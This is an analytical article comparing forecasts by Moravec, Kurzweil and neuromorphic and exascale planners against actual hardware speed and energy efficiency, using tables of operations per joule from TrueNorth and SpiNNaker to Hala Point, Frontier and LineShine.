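| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $10,000, 2020 or 2030 | 2080 Ti | Met | Met | Met |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000, 2020s | 5080 | 1.8 times too slow | Met | Met |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2×10¹⁶ for $1,000, 2019 | 2080 Ti | 1,500 times too slow | 190 times too slow | 46 times too slow |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ for $1,000, about 2020 | 2080 Ti | 750 times too slow | 93 times too slow | 23 times too slow |
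| Kurzweil, 2005, chart only | 10¹⁶ for $1,000, 2025 | 5080 | 180 times too slow | 44 times too slow | 11 times too slow |

Moravec's 1988 forecast came true early. By 2016, two Titan X graphics cards could together perform more than 10¹³ 32-bit operations per second, and they cost far less than $10,000.

Moravec's 1998 forecast runs to the end of the decade and is already on track. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so his $1,000 is worth about $2,000 now. NVIDIA's larger RTX 5090, which has a list price of $1,999, performs slightly more than 10¹⁴ operations per second even at 32 bits.

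A stricter reading would count only general-purpose processors, since Moravec rated the brain by the general-purpose computer needed to imitate it. He knew how much special hardware could distort a comparison, and rated Deep Blue's general-purpose power at only 1,000 MIPS, although its chess chips did the work of 3 million. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at five billion cycles per second, performs 3×10¹¹ instructions per second, 300 times too few to match his estimate for the brain. But Moravec based that whole estimate on detecting edges and movement, which means doing the same simple arithmetic at every point in an image. Graphics cards do this well, so a graphics card seems a fair test.

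Moravec's forecast was less accurate for memory. He assumed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, and expected cheap machines to have this too. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less. Adding $1,000 of ordinary memory to the computer would close only a small part of that gap.

Both of Kurzweil's deadlines for a $1,000 machine have passed, and the hardware fell far short at every precision. Even the 4-bit rates favor his forecasts. If one of his calculations is a multiplication and an addition, as in most neural networks, it counts as two operations on a graphics card, and every shortfall in his rows doubles.

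His chart failed because it assumed growth that was too fast. Personal computers already performed more than 10⁹ calculations per second in 2005, so reaching 10¹⁶ by 2025 required a gain of up to ten millionfold, or one doubling about every ten months. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil puts the actual doubling time at about 16 months. Twenty years at that rate is a gain of about 33,000-fold, which would leave a 2025 computer some 300 times short. The hardware had fallen well behind the schedule in his earlier book, though he wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", the merger of people with AI that he expects around 2045.

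Kurzweil's 2019 date looks much better if the brain performs only 10¹⁴ operations per second, a rate the RTX 2080 Ti reached at 16 bits. But he adopted this lower figure after the deadline had passed. Moravec had published the same number in 1998, so it would be fairer to credit the success to him.

One of Kurzweil's price forecasts cannot be tested yet. His argument for 2045 requires $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). That is 110 times the RTX 5080's 4-bit rate, so the rate would have to double almost seven times in about seven years. The 4-bit rate that $999 buys doubled only once between the two cards, which were more than six years apart.

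### The forecasts scored at 20 watts

Matching the brain's speed on 20 watts is a harder test. Dividing each estimate of the brain's operations per second by 20 watts gives the operations per joule a computer would need, and the table shows how far hardware falls short. The last column uses the peak dense 4-bit efficiency of leading data-centre chips, about 10¹³ operations per joule.

| Forecast | Operations per joule needed | 5080 at 32 bits | 5080 at 16 bits | 5080 at 4 bits | Leading AI chips at 4 bits |
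|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 5×10¹¹ | 3 times short | Met | Met | Met |
| Moravec, 1998, and Kurzweil, 2024 | 5×10¹² | 32 times short | 8 times short | 2 times short | Met |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 5×10¹⁴ | 3,200 times short | 800 times short | 200 times short | 50 times short |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁵ | 6,400 times short | 1,600 times short | 400 times short | 100 times short |

Whether computers have matched the brain's 20 watts at Moravec's 1998 figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second depends on the precision of the arithmetic. On the RTX 5080, that speed takes 640 watts at 32 bits, 160 at 16 bits and 40 at 4 bits. Only the best data-centre chips get below 20 watts, and only at 4 bits. That counts as a match only if 4-bit arithmetic is precise enough to do the retina's job as well as Moravec's programs did, and nobody knows whether it is.

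Reaching the 10¹⁶ calculations per second in Kurzweil's 2005 book would take eleven RTX 5080s, even with 4-bit arithmetic. They would cost about $11,000 and draw 4 kilowatts. If energy efficiency keeps doubling every two years, leading chips will close their fiftyfold gap with the brain in about 2038, nearly twenty years after the date he gave for the $1,000 machine.

### Why an affordable machine can still draw too much power

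A $1,000 computer that ran on 20 watts, as the brain does, would cost $50 per watt. Graphics cards cost about $3 per watt, so $1,000 of them draws 360 watts, 18 times as much as the brain. When $1,000 of such hardware first matches the brain's speed, its efficiency will therefore be one-eighteenth of the brain's, whatever figure a forecaster chooses for that speed. If efficiency doubled every two years, closing the gap would take more than eight further years.

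Paying more per watt doesn't necessarily buy better efficiency. The $10,000 chip in Carlsmith's 2020 list, NVIDIA's V100, draws up to 300 watts, so it costs $33 per watt. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, it performs 3.3×10¹¹ FLOP per joule, slightly fewer than the 16-bit peak of the RTX 2080 Ti, which costs a tenth as much. NVIDIA could charge data centres more for other reasons, such as faster memory and better links between chips.

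For most of the twentieth century, forecasters had little reason to separate the price of computing from its power use. *Will our children become cyborgs?* fitted a line to Kurzweil's chart and found that computing per dollar had doubled every 18.4 months over 80 years. Koomey's doubling time for energy efficiency was 1.57 years, or just under 19 months. A forecaster writing in 1998 could reasonably have assumed that price and energy efficiency would keep improving together.

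Computing per dollar began to grow faster than energy efficiency after about 2000, when voltages stopped falling. In his latest book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. Over a similar 18 years, the efficiency of the best supercomputer on the Green500 rose only 205-fold. Much of the difference comes from precision, since Kurzweil's recent figure is for TPUs, which use low-precision arithmetic, while the Green500 measures 64-bit arithmetic. But the two graphics cards show the same pattern at equal precision, partly because the same money now buys a card that can use more electricity.

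A purchase price also leaves out the cost of electricity. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 360-watt card at full power all year costs about $470, so a little over two years of electricity would cost as much as the card. A machine that did the same work on 20 watts would use about $26 of electricity a year.

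## Neuromorphic programmes and their power targets, 2008 to 2026

In 2008 the American defence research agency DARPA began its SyNAPSE programme to fund hardware, with the stated goal of matching the brain's efficiency. The programme adopted Mead's argument that circuits modelled on neurons would waste less energy than general-purpose processors. Groups at Stanford, Manchester and Heidelberg were already building such machines for neuroscientists. They mostly set targets for the number of neurons and synapses, sometimes with a wattage and rarely with a target year.

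### SyNAPSE and the one-kilowatt goal

In its call for proposals, DARPA put programmable machines a million to a billion times behind biological systems in "complex, real-world environments". It asked for electronics that could scale to biological levels and excluded work that would only refine existing technology. Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's team, quoted the call in *IBM Awarded DARPA funding via SyNAPSE Program* (2008). On how soon the work would succeed, he called the end goal inevitable but "unpredictable".

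The programme itself aimed for a system smaller than a human brain. HRL Laboratories, another contractor, said the later phases targeted about 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses, according to Nanowerk's *Pioneering research to develop electronics that function like biological brains* (2008).

The brain-scale goal came from IBM, which described it in *IBM creates new foundation to program SyNAPSE chips inspired by human brain* (2013). The company aimed in the long term to build a system with ten billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that used "merely one kilowatt of power" and occupied less than two litres, but it gave no date. Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone* repeated the goal a year later.

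IBM could have met its target and still used 50 times as much power as the brain. DARPA's figure of 10¹⁴ synapses was also fairly low. Mead and Merkle had both used 10¹⁵. Modha (2012) traced DARPA's figure to two textbook estimates, 0.6×10¹⁴ and 2.4×10¹⁴.

### IBM's cortical simulations

IBM simulated networks of neurons on supercomputers before it had a neuromorphic chip. In *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009) reported a model with 10⁹ neurons and 10¹³ synapses. It filled the 144 terabytes of memory in Dawn, a Blue Gene machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The simulation ran 83 times slower than real time, at 4.5% of the scale of the human cortex, according to The Register's *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009), though Berkeley Lab, a partner in the work, called it "near real-time".

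The same article estimated that running a human-scale model in real time would need 4 petabytes of memory and more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Scientific American reported that Modha expected the largest supercomputer to do this by 2019. The blog Moral Machines (2009) reported that Dawn drew 1.4 megawatts and that IBM projected the 2019 run would need a dedicated nuclear power plant.

The published figures allow a rough check:

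**1.4 megawatts × 83 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 2.6 gigawatts**

That power estimate is for 2009 hardware. Supercomputers then doubled in efficiency about every 2.1 years, which over ten years would have cut the power needed to roughly 100 megawatts, much less than a typical nuclear plant produces. Frontier reached 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in 2022 on about 20 megawatts. If that speed is enough, the forecast date was three years too early and the power estimate was far too high.

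In 2012 IBM ran its next simulation, a model with 10¹⁴ synapses, on Sequoia, a newer Blue Gene machine. It ran 1,500 times slower than real time. Modha later estimated that a computer able to run it in real time would need 12 gigawatts, more than four times the figure from Dawn, for half as many synapses on more efficient hardware. FLOP counts are evidently a poor guide to the power such a simulation needs, probably because the processors spend so much time exchanging signals.

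Other neuroscientists disputed what IBM had simulated. Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project, wrote that it was "no big deal to simulate a billion points interacting" on a big enough computer, according to Silicon UK's *Expert Scratches Holes In IBM Cat Brain Claims*. With the 2012 run, Modha clarified that the team had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

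### TrueNorth

IBM's TrueNorth chip came out in August 2014. It has 4,096 cores. In each core, 256 incoming lines cross the inputs of 256 neurons, and every crossing can act as a synapse. The whole chip has about a million neurons and, in IBM's rounding, 256 million synapses. Each core stores its connections next to its neurons, and its circuits work mainly when a signal, or spike, arrives. The chip therefore avoids much of the data movement that Mead had blamed for computers' inefficiency.

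Modha's *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014) gave the SyNAPSE chip's power as 70 milliwatts and its efficiency as 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, or 4.6×10¹⁰ per joule. DARPA (2014) claimed that the chip used two orders of magnitude less energy than conventional computers on pattern-recognition benchmarks.

TrueNorth met DARPA's metric of a million neurons, but with ordinary transistors from a Samsung factory. SyNAPSE had begun with a search for new nanoscale devices that would behave like synapses, and IBM's team had hoped for ten billion synapses per square centimetre. Modha's figures for power and power density imply that the chip has an area of about 3.5 square centimetres, so it holds around 70 million synapses per square centimetre, less than a hundredth of what the team had hoped for.

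Modha also described the next step, a rack of 4,096 chips with four billion neurons, a trillion synapses and a power draw of about 4 kilowatts. At 70 milliwatts each, the chips would use less than 300 watts of that. The other 93% would go to supporting hardware, such as boards, links and power supplies, or to the chips themselves if they ran heavier workloads than in the 70-milliwatt test.

A hundred such racks would hold 10¹⁴ synapses and draw 400 kilowatts, 400 times IBM's target. The chips alone would draw 27 kilowatts. The largest TrueNorth machine IBM later announced, for the US Air Force, had 64 chips.

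### Neurogrid, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS

Boahen started the Neurogrid project at Stanford in 2006 to emulate a million neurons at the speed of real ones. The finished board used analog circuits for the neurons and digital signals between its 16 chips, and ran on about 3 watts. It averaged 5,000 synapses per neuron, or five billion in total. Scaled to 10¹⁴ synapses, it would use 60 kilowatts, which would make it much more efficient than the planned TrueNorth rack.

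Neurogrid did so well on this measure because it didn't store its synapses separately. They were simplified connections that could not be adjusted individually, so the machine could not model learning. Boahen told Scientific American that realistic synapses would need circuit elements with about a thousandth of the area.

In 2013 Boahen made one of the field's few dated forecasts. He and Chris Eliasmith of the University of Waterloo planned hardware for Spaun, a model brain of 2.5 million neurons that could copy handwritten digits and recall lists. A conventional computer took 2.5 hours to simulate one second of Spaun's activity. The two researchers expected a prototype in three years and a full system in five. By then, Boahen said, autonomous robots would have brains that used as much electricity as a mobile phone.

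The project's chip, Braindrop, appeared in 2019 with 4,096 neurons instead of millions. Its designers reported that it used 0.38 picojoules per "equivalent" synaptic operation, or 2.6×10¹² operations per joule, more than 50 times TrueNorth's figure. "Equivalent" operations are those a conventional design would have needed for the same result, and Braindrop performed fewer.

SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS became the neuromorphic part of the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013. SpiNNaker, led by Steve Furber at Manchester, simulates neurons in software on large numbers of low-power processors of the kind used in phones. Its target was to simulate 500 million neurons. According to Furber, the public machine launched in March 2016 with half a million cores, and the complete version, with a million cores in 11 cabinets, has 1% of the human brain's capacity. Each chip has 18 cores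 and uses about a watt, so the complete machine's chips alone draw around 56 kilowatts.

BrainScaleS, in Heidelberg, had a target of four million analog neurons, which run up to 10,000 times faster than real ones. Scientific American reported that the higher speed makes it use about 10,000 times more energy than equivalent processes in the brain. But speed alone raises power, not energy, because a circuit that draws 10,000 times the power and finishes 10,000 times sooner uses the same energy for each signal.

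### Hasler and Marr's route to a brain-size machine

Two engineers at Georgia Tech, Hasler and Marr, published the most detailed plan in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* (2013). They argued that analog circuits made with ordinary chip technology could approach the brain's efficiency, and tied this to a transistor size of 10 nanometres rather than a year.

Their estimate of how much computing the brain does is much higher than most forecasters'. They assumed 10¹⁵ synapses and supposed that dendrites, a neuron's input branches, do a job similar to spotting a word in speech. To do this, a digital computer would need about 11 multiply-accumulates per synapse, 1,000 times a second, whether or not a signal arrives.

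**10¹⁵ synapses × 11 × 1,000 per second ≈ 10¹⁹ multiply-accumulates per second**

Hasler and Marr printed a figure of 10²⁰ multiply-accumulates per second for the brain, ten times what their formula gives. They divided it by 20 watts to get 5×10¹⁸ multiply-accumulates per joule. Merkle's count of nerve signals gives 2×10¹⁴ operations per joule. Correcting the tenfold error still leaves Hasler and Marr's estimate more than 2,000 times higher than Merkle's, because Merkle counted only signals that arrive.

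From there they worked out how far each change in the circuits would take a machine.

| Circuit | Multiply-accumulates per joule |
|---|---|
| Digital, 32-bit | 10¹⁰ |
| Digital, 8-bit | 1.7×10¹¹ |
| Analog multiplication | 10¹³ |
| Analog dendrites, dedicated design | 4.5×10¹⁵ |
| Analog dendrites at 0.18 volts | 4.5×10¹⁶ |
| Brain, as printed | 5×10¹⁸ |

They believed that the digital values were near a limit, since 32-bit efficiency had only doubled in 11 years. The analog steps depend on the floating-gate transistor, the device used in flash memory. Like the transistors in Mead's 2022 design, it stores a weight and multiplies by it, and it can also adjust the weight as the network learns.

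Dendrite circuits save more energy because each step of the computation starts close to its inputs and has little wiring to charge. Lowering the voltage from 2.5 to 0.18 volts, about the level in biological cells, cuts energy use by roughly another factor of ten. Hasler and Marr expected smaller transistors to close some of the remaining hundredfold gap.

The machine would need 300,000 chips, each two centimetres square. Engineers would stack them 30 deep, with 100 stacks on a board and 100 boards in a small rack. The chips would cost about $20 million. A digital version would need an estimated 10 to 20 million chips.

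Hasler and Marr gave no total power for this machine, but one can be calculated from their figures. They assumed a cautious 10¹⁶ multiply-accumulates per joule for possible commercial chips. At that efficiency, their printed rate of 10²⁰ per second would take 10 kilowatts. Their best circuit would reduce this to 2.2 kilowatts, and the corrected count to about 240 watts. IBM's one-kilowatt goal falls within this range.

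These totals cover computation only, and sending signals could easily use more energy. Moving one bit to a neighbouring chip takes about 31 picojoules, so sending a trillion spikes a second would take about 30 watts. Sending a spike across a board takes about 2 nanojoules, so one watt would be enough for only 0.05% of them. Looking up each spike's destination in a neighbouring memory chip would take 500 watts.

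For that reason they wanted nearly all connections to stay within a chip. In the cortex, over 90% of neurons likewise send signals to others nearby. Neurons also have to fire rarely, about once every two seconds on average. A design that represents numbers by rapid firing would use at least 100 times as much power for communication.

Just loading 10¹⁵ synaptic weights of 10 bits each takes about 10 kilowatts if done in 15 minutes, or 109 watts if spread over a day.

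### How the roadmap's assumptions fared

The supposed limit on digital efficiency was the first to be exceeded. KAIROS performs 3.7×10¹⁰ multiply-accumulates per joule in 64-bit arithmetic, counting the power of the whole machine, which is almost four times that limit for 32-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, NVIDIA's B200 has a dense peak of about 2×10¹² multiply-accumulates per joule, twelve times the roadmap's value.

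Floating-gate transistors did not shrink as expected. Hasler and Marr saw a "very low" risk that industry would never sell a 10-nanometre version. Flash makers stopped at about 14 or 15 nanometres in the mid-2010s and began stacking layers of larger cells instead. That made memory cheaper per bit, but it did not provide the small, flat arrays of synapses in the roadmap.

Analog multiplication has reached roughly the efficiency that Hasler and Marr projected. In 2023 IBM reported a speech-recognition chip with 35 million analog memory cells, made of phase-change material instead of floating gates, that performed up to 1.2×10¹³ operations per joule. That equals 6×10¹² multiply-accumulates per joule, within the projected range of 10¹² to 10¹³. But leading digital chips now peak at about 5×10¹² at 4-bit precision, so analog circuits no longer have the thousandfold lead that Hasler and Marr expected.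 Most of the projected gain depends on dendrite circuits, which have not appeared in any large system.

### Hala Point, Darwin Monkey and NorthPole

Intel's Hala Point, delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box about the size of a microwave oven. Intel says it has 1.15 billion neurons, 128 billion synapses and a maximum power of 2,600 watts. In August 2025 Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, with 960 chips, more than two billion neurons, over 100 billion synapses and a typical power of about 2,000 watts.

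SpiNNaker's successor, SpiNNaker2, uses chips with 152 cores each. In 2025, Sandia began using a SpiNNaker2 machine with about 175 million simulated neurons.

The table compares these systems with IBM's goal and the brain. The efficiency values for Neurogrid, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS are order-of-magnitude estimates based on published energies per synaptic event. A dash means there is no comparable value for the whole system.

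| System | Neurons | Synapses | Watts | Synaptic operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's goal | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 1,000 | — |
| TrueNorth, one chip | 10⁶ | 2.6×10⁸ | 0.07 | 4.6×10¹⁰ |
| TrueNorth, planned rack | 4×10⁹ | 10¹² | 4,000 | 3×10⁹ |
| Neurogrid | 10⁶ | 5×10⁹ | 3 | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ |
| SpiNNaker, a million cores | about 10⁹ | about 10¹² | 56,000 (chips only) | about 10⁸ |
| BrainScaleS, target | 4×10⁶ | about 10⁹ | — | about 10¹⁰ |
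| Hala Point | 1.15×10⁹ | 1.28×10¹¹ | 2,600 | 1.5×10¹¹ |
| Darwin Monkey | 2×10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 2,000 | — |
| Brain | 8.6×10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 20 | 3.5×10¹² to 5×10¹⁴ |

The value for the planned rack assumes that every chip runs at the same rate as in the 70-milliwatt test. The brain's lower value assumes 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.7 signals per second, and its higher value assumes 10¹⁵ synapses and 10 signals per second.

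NorthPole, IBM's successor to TrueNorth, is missing from the table because it has no spiking neurons. Modha's team presented the chip in 2023. It runs ordinary neural networks in 8-, 4- or 2-bit arithmetic and keeps the weights in memory beside its computing circuits. A later rack of 288 NorthPole cards performs 1.15×10¹⁷ 4-bit operations per second on 30 kilowatts, or 3.8×10¹² operations per joule. That is somewhat below the peak 4-bit efficiency of a leading graphics chip, though the NorthPole figure includes the servers' power.

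### Scaling Hala Point to 10¹⁴ synapses

Hala Point has the most synapses of the recent machines with a stated wattage. Scaling its power by synapse count gives:

**2,600 watts × (10¹⁴ ÷ 1.28×10¹¹) ≈ 2 million watts**

The figure for Darwin Monkey is also 2 megawatts. Both figures are about 2,000 times IBM's target of one kilowatt and 100,000 times the brain's 20 watts. If efficiency doubled every two years from 2024, the power needed would fall to IBM's target in about 2046 and to the brain's level in about 2057.

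I wouldn't put much weight on those dates, since synapses per watt have not followed that trend. Hala Point has 5×10⁷ synapses per watt, while IBM's rack of 2014 would have had 2.5×10⁸. Part of the reason is that TrueNorth's synapses are much simpler than Loihi 2's. A TrueNorth synapse is either on or off, and its strength is chosen from a few values that the neuron's synapses share. Loihi 2 can store an 8-bit weight for each synapse and change it as the network learns.

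The scaling also ignores how often the synapses are active. Hala Point can process 3.8×10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second, or about 3,000 for each of its synapses, while a synapse in the brain may receive one signal a second or fewer. Counting operations instead of synapses gives a very different answer. At 0.7 signals per second, 10¹⁴ synapses produce 7×10¹³ operations per second, and Hala Point's circuits would use about 480 watts to process them, which is within IBM's target. With 10¹⁵ synapses and ten signals per second, the circuits would use 68 kilowatts.

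So most of the 2 megawatts would go to storing the synapses and running circuits that are much faster than a brain needs. Engineers could in principle have each circuit serve many synapses in turn, but it would then have to fetch the weights from a separate memory, which these designs are meant to avoid.

More detailed neuron models could push the power up again. Most of these machines use simple neurons that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. Hasler and Marr estimate that solving the electrical equations of the dendrites digitally takes about 500 multiply-accumulates per synapse at each time step, compared with one in a simple network. A high synapse count also doesn't guarantee that a machine can do anything useful, because nobody knows how to set 10¹⁴ weights so that a spiking network does what a brain does.

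### Why a synaptic operation is not a FLOP

When a spike reaches a synapse on a chip such as TrueNorth, the circuit looks up the connection and adds a small whole number to the neuron's running total. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike is either present or absent. This is less arithmetic than a 16-bit FLOP. But the energy per synaptic operation usually also covers delivering the spike, reading the memory and updating the neuron. A chip's peak FLOP rate leaves out this kind of overhead.

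The larger difficulty is that a neuromorphic chip skips synapses that carry no signal. A graphics processor running the same network as an ordinary matrix calculation would multiply and add for every connection at every step, including the zeros. If one connection in 100 carries a signal, a single synaptic operation replaces 100 multiply-accumulates, or 200 FLOPs. The advantage disappears when every neuron is active, and it can even reverse, because a neuron that signals by its firing rate may need up to 15 spikes to convey one 4-bit number.

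Intel claims more than 1.5×10¹³ 8-bit operations per joule for Hala Point on conventional neural networks, almost four times the B200's dense peak at that precision. Intel's test used a network with nine tenths of its connections removed and only about a tenth of its neurons active at a time, so the machine skipped about 99 of every 100 operations credited to it. Counting only the operations it performed gives 1.5×10¹¹ per joule, which is the same as its rate of synaptic operations and about one twenty-seventh of the B200's peak.

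Neither number is misleading if the reader knows what was counted. The higher one is relevant to someone whose task can run on such a sparse network. The lower one seems fairer for a comparison with the brain, just as dense rates seem fairer for AI chips.

### Energy tests against graphics processors

Running the same task on both kinds of hardware avoids the problem of units, though the result then depends on the task.

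Graphics processors have done surprisingly well at simulating brain tissue. In 2018, James Knight and Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex tested them on a standard model of a square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and about 300 million synapses, and found that they used as little as a fourteenth of the energy that SpiNNaker had needed. Furber's group then reorganised its software and ran the model in real time, twice as fast as the best graphics processor result at that point. It reported energy use comparable to that of modern graphics processors. This was a respectable result for SpiNNaker's design, since its chips were much older technology by then, but it did not show the kind of efficiency advantage that the brain has.

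Neuromorphic chips do better on small tasks that arrive one at a time. In a 2018 test by Peter Blouw and colleagues, Intel's first Loihi chip used about 109 times less energy than an NVIDIA graphics card to recognise a spoken keyword. Processing many recordings at once would have narrowed this gap, because a single short recording leaves most of a graphics card's circuits idle. Loihi used only about five times less energy than a low-power chip designed for neural networks.

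IBM's results for NorthPole should be read with similar caution. IBM reported that the chip classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics processor made on a comparable 12-nanometre process. On a language model with three billion parameters, it was 73 times as energy-efficient as the graphics processor with the next-fastest response. A different graphics processor was the most energy-efficient in that comparison, and IBM's claim against it was about speed.

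Loihi 2 has so far shown a small energy advantage on language models. Researchers reported in 2025 that a 370-million-parameter model, redesigned to avoid large matrix multiplications, used about half as much energy on Loihi 2 as a conventional model used on a small graphics processor. They described the results as preliminary.

### Research tools on small budgets

The people who ran these programmes would object to being judged on power use alone, because Neurogrid, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS were instruments for neuroscience. Neurogrid ran models of the cortex hundreds to thousands of times faster than conventional digital simulations, and BrainScaleS could simulate a day of neural activity in ten seconds. Giacomo Indiveri of the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich told Scientific American that seeing which models work in physical hardware gives "insight into why the brain is built the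 way it is".

IBM made a similar case for TrueNorth. Modha wrote that the team had not built a brain, and called the chip "a direction and not a destination". He attributed the brain's advantage to its materials and its architecture, and said IBM had worked only on the architecture. By that standard the work produced a result, because NorthPole keeps TrueNorth's central idea of putting memory beside the circuits that use it.

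Funding was also modest. By August 2013, IBM and its partners had received about $53 million from DARPA over five years, roughly the price of Intel's 1996 supercomputer. By that autumn, SyNAPSE as a whole had spent more than $100 million. The Human Brain Project set aside about €100 million of its planned €1 billion for neuromorphic hardware.

Hasler and Marr thought that a brain-size system was technically feasible, given the funding and staff, and that hardware was probably not the main obstacle. They thought it would be harder to find out which computations make the brain efficient and put them to use.

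## Roadmaps for efficient supercomputers and chips, 2008 to 2026

Neuromorphic engineers mostly set their targets in neurons and synapses, while planners of supercomputers and ordinary chips used operations per second and watts, so their forecasts can be scored by dividing the first by the second. Few of these planners were trying to match the brain, but their record shows how well engineers predict efficiency when nobody has to guess how much computing a brain does.

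### The exascale study

In 2007 DARPA asked which technologies engineers would need by 2015 to build an exascale computer, one that performs 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. It wanted the machine to draw no more than 20 megawatts and fit in 500 racks. Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, led the study and looked back on it in *The Tops in Flops* (2011).

The power limit works out to 5×10¹⁰ FLOP per joule, or 20 picojoules per FLOP. DARPA set it for practical reasons. Blue Waters, a supercomputer then under construction in Illinois, was to draw 15 megawatts for 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At that efficiency, a machine capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would have needed 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear plant.

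The main difficulty was moving data rather than doing arithmetic. The circuits of the time used about 70 picojoules per operation, and Kogge expected that to fall to between 5 and 10 within a decade. But a 64-bit operation takes in two numbers and produces a third, so almost 200 bits have to travel to or from memory, often several times. Counting the energy used to move them, Kogge's panel thought a conventional design could do no better in 2015 than 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per FLOP, 50 to 500 times the target.

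The panel therefore started over. One member was Monty Denneau, who had worked on IBM's unfinished TF-1, according to Kogge (2009). Another, Bill Dally of Stanford, sketched a chip with 742 slow processor cores that ran at half a volt instead of one. An exascale machine made from these chips would have filled 583 racks and drawn 67 megawatts. That estimate assumed the cores would seldom need data from distant memory, and a later study put the power at about 500 megawatts.

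Kogge's panel concluded that DARPA could not have its exascale machine by 2015 and perhaps not "anytime in the foreseeable future". In its 2008 report, the panel called the trends at the time "insufficient" for reaching exascale within five to ten years, according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*.

Planners of exascale supercomputers kept the same power limit but pushed back the target date. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing* describes a December 2009 workshop where the target was 2018. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* gives the same year for a machine that would use less than 20 megawatts and cost under $200 million. By 2014 the target had moved to 2020, and Villa, Johnson and colleagues at NVIDIA wrote that energy efficiency still had to improve more than 20-fold.

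### Frontier and LineShine

In June 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, became the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, drawing about 21 megawatts. IT-Online's report on the June 2026 list gives the speed and efficiency of the two machines that now rank above Frontier, El Capitan and China's LineShine. TOP500 reported no changes among the ten fastest machines in November.

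| Machine | FLOP per second | Megawatts | Picojoules per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's target for 2015 | 10¹⁸ | 20 | 20 |
| Blue Waters, multiplied by 100 | 10¹⁸ | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Dally's design | 10¹⁸ | 67 | 67 |
| Dally's design, later estimate | 10¹⁸ | 500 | 500 |
| Frontier, 2022 | 1.1×10¹⁸ | 21 | 19 |
| El Capitan, 2026 | 1.8×10¹⁸ | 30 | 16 |
| LineShine, 2026 | 2.2×10¹⁸ | 42 | 19 |

Frontier met the efficiency target seven years after DARPA's date, because it drew slightly more than 20 megawatts but was also slightly faster than required. Its efficiency was measured on a benchmark, while Dally's figure of 67 megawatts assumed that the machine would run at its peak rate. Frontier also fits into 74 cabinets, but its contract was worth more than $600 million, far above the target price.

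So the panel was right about 2015 but too pessimistic about the years after it. If engineers could have built Dally's design in 2015, and efficiency had then doubled every 2.3 years, as it did at the top of the Green500, the power needed would have fallen from 67 megawatts to 20 by 2019. Starting from the later estimate of 500 megawatts, it would have taken until about 2026. The actual date falls between the two.

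The panel's figure for conventional designs was too pessimistic for Linpack, the benchmark behind these rankings. The Green500 leader of November 2014 used 190 picojoules per FLOP, less than a fifth of the best value Kogge had thought possible for 2015. But Kogge was concerned about data movement, which matters more in the HPCG benchmark. LineShine performs 2.2×10¹⁶ FLOP per second on HPCG. If it draws as much power there as on Linpack, it uses about 1,900 picojoules per FLOP, which in 2026 is still within the range the panel gave for 2015.

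LineShine is twice as fast as Frontier but draws twice the power, so the fastest machine is no more efficient than the fastest one four years earlier. This is partly because LineShine uses only general-purpose processors, while Frontier gets nearly all its speed from graphics processors. El Capitan uses newer AMD chips than Frontier and is 17% more efficient.

A computer with the exascale target's efficiency would perform 10¹² operations per second on 20 watts. That rate matches Moravec's 1970s estimate for the brain but almost no later estimates.

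### AMD's goals and the zettascale projection

AMD has set public efficiency goals since 2014. Its first was to make notebook processors 25 times as efficient by 2020, and it reported a 31.7-fold gain. AMD measured typical-use efficiency, which includes idle time, so the result is little help in comparing processors with the brain.

In 2021 AMD set a goal of making its processors for AI training and scientific computing 30 times as energy-efficient in 2025 as in 2020. In June 2025 the company reported a 38-fold gain for a system with one general-purpose processor and four of its MI355X chips. It calculated the gain from a weighted mix of 64-bit arithmetic for science and lower-precision arithmetic for AI.

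Most of the gain must have come from the low-precision part. Lux, which has more than 4,000 MI355X chips, has a 64-bit peak of 0.317 exaflops, or at most 8×10¹³ FLOP per second per chip. Each chip is rated at 1,400 watts, so it performs less than 6×10¹⁰ 64-bit FLOP per joule. KAIROS as a whole machine is more efficient than that. AMD met its goal, but a forecaster who applied the 38-fold gain to scientific computing would greatly overestimate the improvement.

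Kaarsberg and Shankar (2024) report in *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap* that AMD then set a higher goal of a 100-fold improvement by 2027. When AMD announced the 38-fold result, it added a goal of making whole racks 20 times as efficient between 2024 and 2030, and both deadlines are still ahead.

AMD has been more cautious about 64-bit supercomputers. In February 2023 its chief executive, Lisa Su, projected that a zettascale machine, which would perform 10²¹ FLOP per second, would still draw about 500 megawatts around 2035, assuming that the efficiency of supercomputers doubles every 2.2 years. Such a machine would perform 2×10¹² FLOP per joule.

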